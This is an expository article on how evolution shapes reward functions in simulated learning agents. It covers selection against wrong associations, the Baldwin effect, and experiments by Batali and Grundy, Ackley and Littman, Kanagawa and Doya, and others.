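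Whether selection removes a wrong association depends on the environment. UBC describes an experiment by Dykhuizen and Dean that shows the same dependence in two competing strains of *E. coli* with different genes for digesting lactose. On glucose, the strains showed no significant difference in fitness, but on lactose, one had a disadvantage of 0.033 per generation. Similarly, a reward function that wrongly values red berries has no disadvantage for selection to act on where red berries don't grow.

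A correct association doesn't last long either once the danger that produced it is gone. With no selection (s = 0) and a one-way mutation rate of 0.01, half of the population has lost it after 69 generations. If red berries then return, many agents will have to be poisoned before selection restores the dislike.

**Errors that barely affect fitness.** Selection doesn't remove a badly wrong reward value if the agent makes the same choices with it, as with the short-sighted forager's bonus for walking. Selection also has little power over an error that changes a choice between two nearly equal options, because an agent that picks the slightly worse of two berries loses almost nothing.

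A wrong association can spread because it shares a genome with a useful reward, since the outer loop copies whole genomes or large pieces of them. Suppose a genome has a new reward that helps its agents find water, which raises their fitness by 10 percent, and also a false liking that lowers it by 2 percent. Its fitness is 1.1 × 0.98, or about 1.08, so it spreads through a population that has neither, and the error becomes nearly universal. Crossover or mutation may later produce a genome with the useful reward and without the error. But that genome is only 2 percent fitter than the genomes that carry both, so it needs about 455 generations to rise from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent.

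Designers choose how often crossover separates genes. Batali and Grundy's agents had one network that supplied rewards and another that learned. Offspring usually inherited both networks from the same parent. Crossover never divided a network, because a network's performance depends on the whole pattern of its weights. An error in the reward network could therefore spread along with good behavior encoded in the learning network.

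Selection can protect a pair of errors that cancel each other. An agent might see red berries as green and green berries as red, and have a reward function that assigns high value to red berries, which are poisonous, and low value to green ones, which are wholesome. It eats the wholesome berries because they look red to it. A mutation that corrects only its vision or only its reward function would make it eat the poisonous ones. To remove both errors without harm, both corrections would have to occur in the same offspring, which at a rate of 0.01 each happens once in 10,000 births, and that offspring would be no fitter than its parent.

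Batali and Grundy found pairs of this kind in agents that predicted the result of each action and then chose the action whose predicted result their reward network scored highest. They suggest that the reward networks of the first generations were close to random, so accurate predictions had no advantage, and the agents that did best were those whose false predictions happened to suit their false rewards. Later reward networks would then have evolved to work with distorted predictions, without selection pressure to become accurate. If a designer moves an evolved reward function from such an agent to one that predicts correctly, false predictions no longer cancel the function's errors.

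### The Baldwin effect and errors hidden by innate behavior

In animals and in many simulations, the genome sets both the reward function and what the agent does at birth. The agent can then avoid red berries either because it has learned to or because it was born avoiding them.

Behavior that early generations have to learn often becomes innate in later ones. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the Baldwin effect. It resembles the inheritance of acquired skills, but nothing that an agent learns enters its genome. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* attributes the effect to the harm an animal can suffer while it is still learning. An animal that is slow to learn to walk is more likely to die young, so selection favors any genetic change that speeds up the learning. Likewise, a forager that has to eat five red berries before it learns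 to avoid them is harmed by all five, so selection favors mutants that are born reluctant and may need only one, or that never eat them at all.

Nolfi and Floreano describe a simple model of the process that Hinton and Nowlan built in 1987. Each of a genome's 20 genes either fixes one connection in a neural network as present or absent, or leaves it open to learning. The network is useful only if all 20 connections are right, and the agent learns by trying random settings for the open ones. Without learning, evolution has to find one combination out of 2²⁰, about a million, and a genome with 19 right connections does no better than one with none. With learning, an agent that has ten connections fixed correctly and ten open has 1,024 combinations to try. One more correct gene reduces that to 512, so the agent succeeds earlier in life and gains more fitness. Selection can therefore favor correct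 genes one at a time, and the connections that agents used to learn become fixed in the genome.

Batali and Grundy point out that the experimenters decided when an agent in the model had found the right answer. The model therefore omits the most important problem here, which is that an agent with an evolved reward function has to rely on that function even though it may be wrong.

The process also doesn't always finish, and it can end at a behavior other than the one agents learn. Nolfi and Floreano cite Mayley's finding that more of a learned behavior becomes innate when learning reduces fitness more. Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing (2019), in *How learning can change the course of evolution*, simulated foragers in a world with two foods, where each season favored one of them. The agents learned to specialize during their lives, and none learned to be a generalist. But when the seasons changed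 quickly, they evolved to be born generalists, because that was a good starting point for specializing in either food.

Under the Baldwin effect, selection against wrong associations first strengthens and then weakens. A reward function influences behavior only through learning, so in an agent that learned nothing, s would be zero for every error in the reward function. Once agents learn, those with better reward functions behave better and leave more copies. Their good behavior then becomes innate, so it depends less on the reward function. Batali and Grundy write that the evolved motivation system "first makes improvement by learning possible, and then reduces its necessity."

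Innate behavior can hide an error in the reward function from selection. Suppose that a liking for red berries would reduce an agent's fitness by 20 percent, but agents are born with an aversion that prevents 98 percent of the harm. The selection coefficient s against the liking then falls from 0.2 to 0.004, which is below the mutation rate of 0.01, and selection can no longer maintain the right valuation. The population may go on avoiding red berries for many generations while its reward functions come to favor them. If a mutation weakens the aversion, or the agents move to a place where the same poison is in a blue berry that they aren't born avoiding, they will learn to eat the poison.

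The innate aversion hides the error only as long as it is strong enough to keep agents from eating red berries often. An agent that still explores will occasionally eat one, and if its reward function rewards the taste, it will learn to eat more. Innate behavior also hides mistaken rewards much better than mistaken penalties. Agents born with a habit of eating nuts encounter them constantly, so a reward function that penalized nuts would soon train the agents out of a useful behavior, and selection would quickly remove that error.

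Starting every agent without innate behavior, as the basic method does, prevents that behavior from hiding errors in the rewards. In one of Batali and Grundy's designs, the evolved rewards matched true fitness more closely when agents could not inherit their starting behavior, but the agents performed much worse. Changing the environment between generations may also help. Kozielska and Weissing found that learning was less likely to evolve in relatively constant environments, where agents could forage well on innate behavior alone. When the good foods keep changing, agents have to keep learning, and errors in the rewards that guide their learning continue to reduce their fitness.

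## Simulations in which the right valuation is known

To measure how much error selection leaves in a reward function, a researcher has to know what every outcome is really worth, which nobody knows in nature. Batali and Grundy used simulated worlds with only sixteen states each, and a table lists how much fitness an agent gains or loses by entering each state. They could therefore compare the evolved valuation of each state with the true one.

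### Three worlds of sixteen states

An agent in these worlds is in one of the states 0 to 15 and can take one of four actions, numbered 0 to 3. A *physics function* determines which state follows, and a fitness function gives each state a value of +1, 0 or −1. Both functions are deterministic. Batali and Grundy chose this abstract form because, in grids with food, poison and predators, it is often unclear how much the details of the model influence what evolves. They also wanted to give the agent no clue about which features of its world matter, so it perceives each state only as a four-digit binary number, such as 1100 for state 12.

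The three worlds have different rules:

- In *count-flip*, each action flips one of the four digits. States with two 1s are worth +1, states with three or four are worth −1, and the rest are worth 0.
- In *mod-inc*, the agent moves ahead by the number of its action, from zero to three states, and starts again from 0 after 15. A state is worth its remainder on division by 3, minus 1.
- In *small-world*, every action moves the agent one, two or three states ahead, but how far a given action takes it depends on the state. Multiples of 4 are worth +1, the states just after them −1, and all others 0.

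The design that gave the clearest results has two neural networks. The *action network* uses the current state to set the probabilities of the agent's actions, so an agent without a clear preference tries different ones. The *reward network*, which Batali and Grundy call the reinforcement network, stays fixed during the agent's life. It scores the state that follows each action with a number between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, a learning rule changes the action network so that the agent is more likely to take the same action in that state again. Otherwise the rule makes the action less likely, with a learning rate one tenth as large. The rule only uses whether the score is above 0.5, so a score of 0.6 has the same effect as a score of 1.

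This arrangement comes from Ackley and Littman, whose evaluating network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Here the network receives only the four digits, and the agent gets no information about fitness. Learning can improve the agent's behavior only if selection has produced a reward network whose scores rise and fall with true fitness.

Each generation had 60 agents. In each *epoch*, an agent faced all sixteen states, and it lived for 100 or 500 epochs. Its fitness was an average over its whole life, so poor early actions lowered it. Fitter agents were more likely to leave offspring, which inherited the connection weights their parent was born with. For comparison, other populations had action networks with fixed weights and did not learn. These agents always did the same thing in the same state, so one epoch was enough to score them. Batali and Grundy ran every condition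 ten times.

### How accurate the valuations became

The table shows the results for this design after 200 generations, followed by three measures of how difficult each world is.

| | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement correlation | about 0.25 | about 0.4 | just over 0.7 |
| Fitness without learning | 0.685 | 0.447 | 0.441 |
| Fitness with 100 epochs of learning | 0.598 | 0.461 | 0.576 |
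| Fitness with 500 epochs of learning | 0.627 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Fitness difficulty | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Physics difficulty | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Action difficulty | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The correlations are averages over the population. In small-world, the correlation reached 0.6 by generation 50 and rose only slowly after that. Giving the agents 500 epochs instead of 100 did not raise the correlation in any world.

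Batali and Grundy don't explain the scale of their fitness figures, which are most likely shares of the best possible score. The figures can't be plain averages of the +1s and −1s, because the population without learning scored 0.685 in count-flip, where an agent that always made the best move would average only 7/16, or about 0.44. That average is low because every flip from a state with two 1s leads to a state worth 0 or −1. Comparisons between conditions in the same world are valid whatever the scale.

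In small-world, 500 epochs of learning raised fitness by more than 40%. In count-flip, agents with 100 epochs of learning did slightly worse than agents that could not learn, and with 500 epochs the difference was not statistically significant. Learning also made no significant difference in mod-inc.

Batali and Grundy attribute this pattern to how hard each world's rules are for a neural network to learn. *Fitness difficulty* is high when states with similar binary numbers have very different fitness, which makes it hard to generalize from one to another. *Physics difficulty* is high when different actions lead to states with very different numbers. *Action difficulty* is high when fitness depends heavily on choosing the right action.

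An agent can do well by inheriting good actions, or by inheriting a good reward network and learning the actions from it. In the second case, evolution has to find the fitness function and the agent's learning has to handle the physics. Both tasks are easiest in small-world, where a state's fitness depends only on its last two digits. A reward network has to count the 1s among all four digits in count-flip, and compute a remainder on division by 3 in mod-inc. Count-flip has a low action difficulty, so evolution can find good actions directly and agents born with them score from the first move, whereas both routes are hard in mod-inc.

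This explanation fits the results but is untested, because there are only three worlds and they differ in several ways at once. A proper test would vary one kind of difficulty and hold the others constant.

Innate behavior can hide errors in a reward function from selection, but it does not seem to explain the errors that remain in this design. Batali and Grundy repeated the runs and gave every newborn agent a random action network, so that no agent could inherit good actions. The reinforcement correlation reached about the same level as before, and fitness was significantly lower.

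In another design, innate behavior mattered much more. These agents had a *prediction network*, which estimated the reward for each possible action, and they usually took the action with the highest estimate. In count-flip, their populations reached a fitness of 0.771 without learning, 0.699 with 100 epochs of learning and 0.616 with 500. After 100 epochs, the reinforcement correlation was barely above zero in count-flip and mod-inc, so the agents were learning from a reward function that carried almost no information about fitness. With 500 epochs, the correlation became positive in all three worlds. Rewards have more influence on behavior when agents learn for longer, so selection probably acted on the reward function more strongly. But in count-flip and mod-inc, agents with 500 epochs of learning still did worse than agents that couldn't learn.

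The agents with the highest score of any design in count-flip, 0.771, did not have accurate values. Their networks' outputs never correlated positively with the true fitness of the states. Such an agent only has to rank four actions correctly in its current state. Its estimates can all be too high in one state and too low in another without affecting that ranking, although this ruins the correlation across states.

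In small-world, learning did not help the first generation, but it did help by generation 20. In one long run of the predicting design, agents of generation 400 performed better at birth than agents of generation 20 did after 100 epochs, an example of the Baldwin effect.

### One agent's rewards, state by state

Batali and Grundy printed the complete reward network outputs of one small-world agent from generation 200. The agent had the two-network design and lived for 100 epochs.

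| States | True fitness | Score from the reward network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | +1 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000, 0.984 |
| 2, 10, 14 | 0 | 0.992, 1.000, 0.745 |
| 3, 6, 7, 11, 15 | 0 | 0.001, 0.145, 0.000, 0.001, 0.000 |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | −1 | 0.004, 0.000, 0.261, 0.005 |

The correlation between these scores and true fitness is 0.71, so the agent is typical of its population. It has no wrong associations in the strict sense, because every beneficial state scores above 0.5 and every harmful state scores below. The errors all concern neutral states. The reward network scores neutral states 2, 10 and 14 almost like the best states, and neutral states 3, 7, 11 and 15 like the worst.

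From state 12, the agent can reach states 13, 14 and 15, none of which is worth +1. At birth it takes action 0, which leads to state 13, where it loses a point. The reward network scores state 13 at 0.005, so learning makes this action less likely. When the agent happens to take action 1 instead, it reaches state 14, which scores 0.745, and learning makes that action more likely. By the end of its life it regularly moves from 12 to 14 and avoids the harm. The false value of state 2 has the same effect in state 0, where the agent used to choose to move to harmful state 1.

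The learning rule helps explain why an error is useful here. On an accurate scale from 0 to 1, harmful states would score 0, neutral states 0.5 and beneficial states 1. But the rule treats any score of 0.5 or less as a failure, so moving to a neutral state would count as a failure just as moving to a harmful one would. In state 12 every action would then fail, and the agent would have no action to settle on. This does happen in state 4, from which the agent can reach states 5, 6 and 7. All three score below 0.5, although only 5 is harmful. The agent was avoiding state 5 by the end of its life, but it could not have learned to do so from its reward network.

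Batali and Grundy mention that the agent misses the best move in states 7 and 11. They don't explain why, but the same false values can. From state 7 the agent can reach state 8, worth +1, and state 10, worth nothing. The reward network scores both at 1.000, so learning reinforces whichever move the agent tries, and the agent settled on state 10. From state 11 it can reach state 12, worth +1, but it goes to state 14.

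Over all sixteen states, the agent's most likely actions earned 1 point at birth and 10 points after learning. The maximum is 12, and the agent missed the other two points in states 7 and 11. The overvalued states thus helped it avoid two losses, in states 0 and 12, but made it miss these two gains. This count is rough because nobody can know what the agent would have learned from other rewards.

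The moves an agent happens to be born with also matter. One agent with the predicting design evolved almost identical scores, including the high ones for states 2, 10 and 14, but it was born making the right moves in states 7 and 11 and kept making them, getting 1 point in each.

### Did the distortions raise fitness?

Such distortions appeared in every simulation Batali and Grundy ran. They concluded that accurate representations seemed to have no adaptive benefit in their worlds, and that a distorted reward function was better than an accurate one. They argue that distortions keep agents out of harmful states and build a strategy into the rewards. Distortions can also narrow what an agent explores, so that it learns about fewer states but in more depth.

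The most extreme example is their third design, in which false predictions cancel out false rewards. The reward network scores the states that a *model network* predicts. After each move, a learning rule trains the model network on what really happened. Even so, the populations' prediction errors grew slightly over the generations, while their fitness rose.

One of these small-world agents was born with a model network that almost always gave 1 as the first digit of its prediction, and training did not change this. The agent therefore almost never predicted a state below 8. This does no harm in small-world, because state 0 has the same fitness as state 8, state 1 the same as state 9, and so on, and it left the reward network with only half as many states to score. Other false predictions were useful in combination with the reward network's scores. In state 1, the agent predicted that action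 1 would lead to state 8 and the other actions to 9 or 10, when action 1 actually leads to state 4 and the others to 2 or 3. Because the reward network scored 8 much higher than 9 and 10, the agent took action 1 and reached state 4, which is worth +1.

These cases show that an agent can make good decisions from false values, and even because of them, but they don't establish that accuracy has no benefit. In the two-network design, learning helped only in the world where the reward networks were most accurate. The networks there separated beneficial from harmful states almost perfectly. Batali and Grundy did not run the most direct test, which would have been to give the same agents true fitness as their reward and see whether they did worse.

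The distortions may also have a simpler cause. Except for state 6, the agent's reward network gives high scores to even numbers and low scores to odd ones, which requires only the last digit. Telling the states worth +1 from neutral even states would require the last two digits. In most offspring, mutation changes every weight by a random amount, so a crude rule that still works after these changes could outcompete a more accurate one that doesn't. The errors would then be a by-product of the evolutionary process rather than an adaptation. The threshold in the learning rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the predicting agents learned from the exact score and evolved the same errors.

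It is unclear how far the result extends to larger worlds, and Batali and Grundy call any generalization from their simulations provisional. In the worlds they studied, each action affected fitness immediately, so a reward function did not need to account for delayed effects. The agents also met every state in every epoch, so no error could survive just because the outcome was rare. Both conditions make accurate rewards easier to evolve than they would be in nature. However, the networks received only four binary digits as input, which gave them few features from which to build a valuation, and richer input might have allowed a better one. Batali and Grundy planned to study worlds with chance and information hidden from the agent.

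### Internal teaching signals

Other researchers had already evolved agents that produce their own learning signals, but they compared performance instead of checking each value against a known answer. Todd and Miller (1991) simulated creatures that live in one of two underwater feeding patches and decide whether to eat the red and green particles that float past. Some particles are food and others are poison, and a creature never receives feedback that would help it tell them apart (*Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks*, 2019). It learns by a Hebbian rule, which changes the connection between two neurons according to their joint activity. Evolution combined with this kind of learning did better than either alone.

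The creatures' networks had only three nodes, so the learning mechanism closely fit the task. Batali and Grundy report a U-shaped relation between the accuracy of the internal reinforcement and how much the creatures used it. Selection therefore did not simply make the creatures rely on the reinforcement more as it became more accurate.

Nolfi and Parisi (1993) evolved a signal that contains more information than a reward, which only measures how good an action was. In supervised learning, a *teaching input* specifies the output that the network should have produced, and a person usually supplies it. Nolfi and Parisi's networks generated their own teaching inputs with extra output nodes, whose incoming weights evolved.

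Nolfi and Floreano describe a later experiment, which Nolfi and Parisi published in 1997, in which a small wheeled robot called Khepera had to find an invisible target two centimeters across in an arena of 60 by 20 centimeters. The robot's infrared sensors detected the walls from about one centimeter away in lives where the walls were dark, and from six centimeters away in lives where they were bright. To search the whole arena, a robot among dark walls has to turn away at the first signal, while a robot among bright walls should keep going until the signal is strong. At birth, a robot had no information about which kind of arena it was in.

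The robot's network had four inputs from the sensors and four outputs. Two outputs set the wheel speeds, and the other two supplied teaching values for them. During the robot's life, a learning rule adjusted the weights of the wheel outputs to bring those outputs closer to the teaching values, while the weights that produced the teaching values stayed fixed. The robot could learn different behavior in the two arenas with the same fixed weights because the sensor readings differed. Nolfi and Parisi placed identical copies of each generation's best robot in the two arenas, and average sensor activity over their lives was 0.11 in the arena with dark walls and 0.24 in the one with bright walls.

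Robots that learned in this way found the target more efficiently than robots from populations without learning, and did better in the kind of arena where they had trained. Nolfi and Parisi then tested what the teaching outputs contained by using them to drive a robot directly. This robot did significantly worse than one that learned from the outputs, which suggests that the outputs were not simply the correct wheel speeds.

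They also gave robots random starting weights for the wheels but kept the evolved teaching weights. Performance stayed low for the robots' whole lives, even though learning steadily reduced the difference between the wheel outputs and the teaching outputs. With evolved starting weights and random teaching weights, learning destroyed the robots' inborn ability. The evolved teaching signal was of little use to networks with starting weights other than those it had evolved to correct.

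Before learning, the robots from populations that could learn performed worse than those from populations that could not. Nolfi and Parisi had found the same result in 1993 and 1994 with environments that did not change. But the learners' early movements made their sensor readings differ more between the two arenas, which helped the robots learn the right behavior for each. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that these robots inherit a predisposition to learn rather than to behave well.

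This kind of signal can also stop working when conditions differ from those during evolution, even if only the length of life changes. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag found in *Robustness in the long run* that self-teaching networks can become unpredictable when they run for longer than the lifetimes used to evolve them. Evolution had selected the signals only for their effects within those lifetimes.

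### Agents that have to evolve their own feedback

In *Machine Learned Learning Machines* (Sheneman and Hintze, 2017), an agent has to learn how to control its own body. It starts 32 steps from a goal on a 64 by 64 grid with one seventh of the squares blocked. Every open square has an arrow pointing to the next square on the shortest route, so finding the way is easy. But the agent has to learn what its four commands, A to D, do. They correspond to moving forward, turning left, turning right and doing nothing, in one of 24 possible orders, and the order changes from life to life. The environment doesn't reward correct moves, so the agent has to work out from what it sees whether its last command did what it should have.

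The agents' brains were Markov Brains, which are evolved networks of logic gates. Sheneman and Hintze added a *feedback gate*, which chooses its output according to a table of probabilities and has one extra input for positive and one for negative feedback. A signal on the positive input makes the gate's recent choices more likely, and one on the negative input makes them less likely. The genome determines which sensor or other gate supplies each signal. Evolution thus had to produce both the part of the brain that learns and the part that evaluates success.

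An agent earned points at every step for being close to the goal, plus a bonus each time it arrived. Its fitness was the product of its scores under all 24 orders of the commands, so an agent that did very well under one order and badly under the others had low fitness. Sheneman and Hintze evolved 300 populations for 500,000 generations under each of three conditions. When the brains could contain only deterministic gates, agents from 225 populations never reached the goal, and agents from the other 75 reached it at most five times. When the brains could contain deterministic and ordinary probabilistic gates, no agent reached it. When they could also contain feedback gates, agents in the 225 populations that succeeded reached it about five times on average, and the best about nine times.

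To check that the agents were using feedback, Sheneman and Hintze tested them again with the probability tables frozen, and performance dropped sharply. They also found that the information the tables contained about the order of the commands rose from about 0.25 at birth to about 0.8 at the end of the task. Agents that reached the goal more often had gained more information, with a correlation of 0.922 after grouping the agents by performance, which removes much of the variation between individuals. These measurements show that the internal feedback taught the agents something true about their bodies, but not how often the feedback was right, since Sheneman and Hintze did not compare the signals with the actual success of each move.

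Of the 300 populations that could use feedback gates, 56 evolved without using them. Their agents followed a rule of thumb that involves no judgement of success. If the arrow pointed straight ahead, they repeated their last action, and otherwise they turned until they moved off the square. They reached the goal 4.89 times on average, compared with 5.33 for the agents that used feedback. (These averages are hard to reconcile with the 75 populations that reportedly never reached the goal, unless that figure refers to failures under only some of the 24 orders.) The agents with feedback gates made several mistakes at first and then navigated flawlessly. Selection for reaching the goal favoured both solutions.

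*Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020) reports a similar mixture of solutions. Its networks saw a bright square wherever there was a reward, but the reward's value was used only in the fitness function and wasn't given to the networks. They still evolved to explore and find the reward. In some networks, certain neurons fired when the bright square was in view and almost stopped firing when it wasn't, as if evolution had built in the knowledge that the square was good. Other networks appeared to have no such neurons.

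## Simulations in which only survival selects

Batali and Grundy calculated a fitness score for every agent and let the high scorers reproduce, but some other simulations use no score. Their agents have offspring once they have stored enough energy and die when it runs out. A reward function then spreads only if the agents that learn from it survive and reproduce. This is closer to nature, but errors in the evolved rewards are harder to recognize because no table lists what each outcome is really worth.

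### Inherited goals in a world with predators

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees for shelter, and walls. According to Montana State University's *GAs in Scientific Models*, an agent with enough stored energy either cloned itself, with mutations, or mated with a nearby agent.

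Each agent had the pair of networks that Batali and Grundy later adopted: an action network that started from inherited weights and learned, and a fixed, inherited *evaluation network*, which turned what the agent sensed into one number for how good its situation was. The reward was the change in the evaluation from one step to the next:

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is what the agent senses at step t, and E is the output of the evaluation network. The learning rule made a move more likely in the same situation if the evaluation rose after it, and less likely if the evaluation fell.

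The rule is called complementary reinforcement back-propagation. *CRBP* explains that each output of the action network is the probability that one binary digit of the action is 1. Suppose the two outputs are 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent draws the digits 1 and 0, which together stand for one of the four directions. If the evaluation then rises, the rule trains the outputs toward 1 and 0; if it falls, toward 0 and 1.

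An agent that learns from changes in its evaluation network's output will learn to eat plants only if the network gives enough weight to the agent's own energy. If the network responded only to how close the nearest plant was, approaching a plant would bring a reward, but eating it could bring a penalty because the plant would disappear.

This reward has the form of potential-based shaping, with the evaluation as the potential and no discount, so an agent planning over its whole life would care only about the evaluation of its final situation. Ackley and Littman's agents did not plan and learned only from the immediate effect of each move.

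Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. Over more than three million steps, its inherited goals became less important for its behavior. At first, agents had to learn to approach plants, guided by their evaluation networks. Later generations were born with this tendency, an example of the Baldwin effect. Good innate behavior then hid the errors of a badly adapted learning system from selection, which Ackley and Littman called *shielding*.

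Kevin Kelly describes another experiment with this world in his book *Out of Control*. Successful agents lived for 25,000 steps, but Ackley noticed that they overlooked some resources, so he edited their genes by hand to make them use those resources. Each edited agent did better than any earlier agent. Yet their populations were always smaller than the naturally evolved ones, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Kelly gives no detailed figures, so this is weak evidence, but it raises a problem for judging evolved values. A change that helps each agent find more food may harm the population, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on whether we judge individual agents or the population.

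### A modern test of the same world

The original study reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world with published code and ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent. The grid is 100 by 100 squares. A move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, and a plant restores up to 100. Agents can reproduce at 60 units, which uses 50. Each collision with a wall removes a tenth of an agent's full health.

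A trial ended when the last agent died, or after 2,000 steps. The survival times therefore describe whole populations.

| Type of agent | Mean survival in steps | Median | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 479 |
| Neural, learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 347 |
| Neural, fixed weights | 905 | 799 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 766 | 132 |
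| Neural, evolution only | 837 | 748 | 92 |
| Decision list, learning and evolution | 1,277 | 1,124 | 902 |
| Decision list, learning only | 1,149 | 980 | 551 |
| Decision list, evolution only | 1,013 | 891 | 254 |

The neural populations survived only 61 steps, or 6 percent, longer when evolution was added to learning. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't test this difference, but their standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 81 steps, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Learning alone had a larger effect. Agents that only learned, with no goals inherited from successful parents, survived 109 steps longer than agents with fixed weights.

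Learning from unselected goals helped, which is surprising because such goals should be wrong about as often as right. One possible reason is that an agent with a fixed network can repeat the same move into a wall until it dies, after only ten collisions, whereas almost any learning will eventually change the move. Another is that a trial continues as long as one agent is alive, so a few agents with lucky goals can make up for many with bad ones.

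Evolution without learning did worse than fixed weights and even a random walk, which suggests that selection had hardly begun to improve the agents. An agent with a full store of energy can walk for about 333 steps, so a full trial of 2,000 steps is only six times as long as it can go without food. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't report the number of generations. If a generation took 100 steps, a full trial would have 20 generations, which is enough for selection to make an error rare if it reduces fitness by a fifth, but not if it reduces fitness by a fiftieth.

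The researchers set the cap because their hardware was limited. Removing it would give selection more time in some trials, but 88 percent of the neural populations with learning and evolution died out before they reached it. These populations needed better goals or better behavior within the first few hundred steps, when selection had had the least time to produce them. The small gain is therefore poor evidence of how accurate inherited goals would become in a population that lasted for thousands of generations. The cap also makes the mean survival times too low, especially for the most successful types, because a population still alive at the cap counts as having survived for exactly 2,000 steps.

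The other agents in the table used *soft decision lists*, ordered rules that learning can adjust gradually, both to choose actions and to evaluate situations. With learning alone, they survived 74 steps longer than the neural agents that had both learning and evolution. Adding evolution extended their survival by another 128 steps, about twice the gain for the neural agents. The benefit of inherited goals thus depended on the learner, as the theory of optimal rewards predicts.

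These figures do not measure whether the surviving agents valued things correctly, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not compare the evolved evaluations with the real effects of plants, walls and carnivores. Learning can also make survival a less reliable sign of good inherited traits. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning kept a population alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction, but also hid badly adapted agents from selection.

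### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya looked at the rewards themselves. Their agents are circles that move around a walled, two-dimensional world and eat by touching food. An agent's chance of dying rises with age and low energy, and its chance of having a child rises with energy. A child receives 40 percent of its parent's energy and a mutated copy of its reward function:

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

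Here n_t is the number of food items the agent eats at step t, and |a_t| is the force with which it moves. Only the two weights evolve. They start near zero and can range from −10 to 10. Each newborn has a random policy, so agents cannot inherit good behavior that would hide errors in the reward function.

Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive weight for food, which provides energy, and a negative one for movement, which uses it up. They ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. The food weight became positive in all five runs, usually above 4. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two.

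Kanagawa and Doya attribute the positive movement weights to newborn agents' need for a reason to explore. An agent that hasn't eaten yet has received no reward for food, but it can learn immediately from a reward for moving. Once the agent has learned to forage, the same reward can harm it by encouraging it to waste energy. They suggest that rewards may need to change between childhood and adulthood.

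The reward for movement can outweigh the reward for food. The energy agents typically used implies a force of about 50 to 100, and they ate about once in 1,000 steps. With a movement weight of just 0.1, an agent would receive a reward of 50 to 100 for its movement between two meals, but at most 10 for the meal itself. Agents with strongly positive movement weights must have received most of their reward for using energy. They survived anyway because moving also brought them into contact with food.

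Further experiments varied how hard food was to find:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per step | Evolved rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.001 | Food positive, movement split |
| Larger | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Similar, with slightly lower movement weights |
| Smaller | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Food slightly positive, no clear trend for movement |
| Food in the center | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no change |
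| Food that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Food positive, movement mostly negative in all five runs |

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that rewards barely evolve when food is easy to get, because selection is weak. This is plausible, but agents in the smaller world also lived 19 times as long as in the baseline. The same ten million steps therefore probably contained far fewer generations, which would slow evolution even if selection were equally strong. Lifetimes and food intake were similar in the baseline and the world with moving food, so comparing those two avoids this problem. In the world with moving food, movement weights became mostly negative, presumably because random movement was less useful than learning where the food was.

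The clearest wrong associations appeared when the researchers added a poisonous food with its own evolving weight. Agents could tell it from normal food by sight. Eating it cost energy (Kanagawa and Doya give the loss as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another), while normal food provided 1. In most runs, the weight for poison still became positive, though lower than the weight for normal food. In a separate experiment with a poor food that provided 0.2, weights ranged from negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a negative weight could help here by making agents focus on normal food.

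The liking for poison is harder to explain. The world held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, so an agent that ate whatever it found would lose 13 to 20 percent of the energy it got from normal food. If this loss reduced fitness by the same proportion, 300 generations would be more than enough to remove the error. The actual reduction in fitness was probably much smaller, perhaps because many agents had little time to act on their rewards. Agents updated their policies only once every 1,024 steps, and an average life in the baseline world allowed about six updates. Agents that lived much longer learned more, and selection on the rewards presumably worked mainly through them. This selection was enough to produce a strong reward for normal food but not a dislike of poison.

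### Mothers that revise the reward function

In these simulations, a parent's experience affects which genes spread but does not change the genes themselves. By contrast, *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes a method called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), which lets mothers revise the reward function before passing it on.

The agents, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional simulated ecosystem with plants that grow, compete and spread their seeds. An Ent lives for up to about 200 seconds of simulated time. Its reward function has a coefficient for each of several outcomes, such as eating, reproducing and picking up a coin. The coefficient for pain stays fixed as a reference for the others.

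An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When it becomes a mother itself, RULE compares the reward it has actually accumulated, A_i, with the amount expected by its age, E_i(τ), and adjusts both the coefficient θ_i and the expectation:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \beta_i\,\text{sign}\left[A_i - E_i(\tau)\right]$$

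$$E_i(\tau) \leftarrow E_i(\tau) + \alpha_i\,\text{sign}\left[A_i - E_i(\tau)\right]$$

The constants α_i and β_i set the size of the adjustments. For example, if a mother received less reward from coins than expected, her child inherits a lower reward for coins and a lower expectation.

Whether coins are good or bad for an Ent affects the update only through which Ents reproduce. If collecting coins takes time away from eating and mating, Ents that collect few coins have more children, and most updates lower the reward for coins. All Ents share one policy network, which learns from the whole population's experience, so Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

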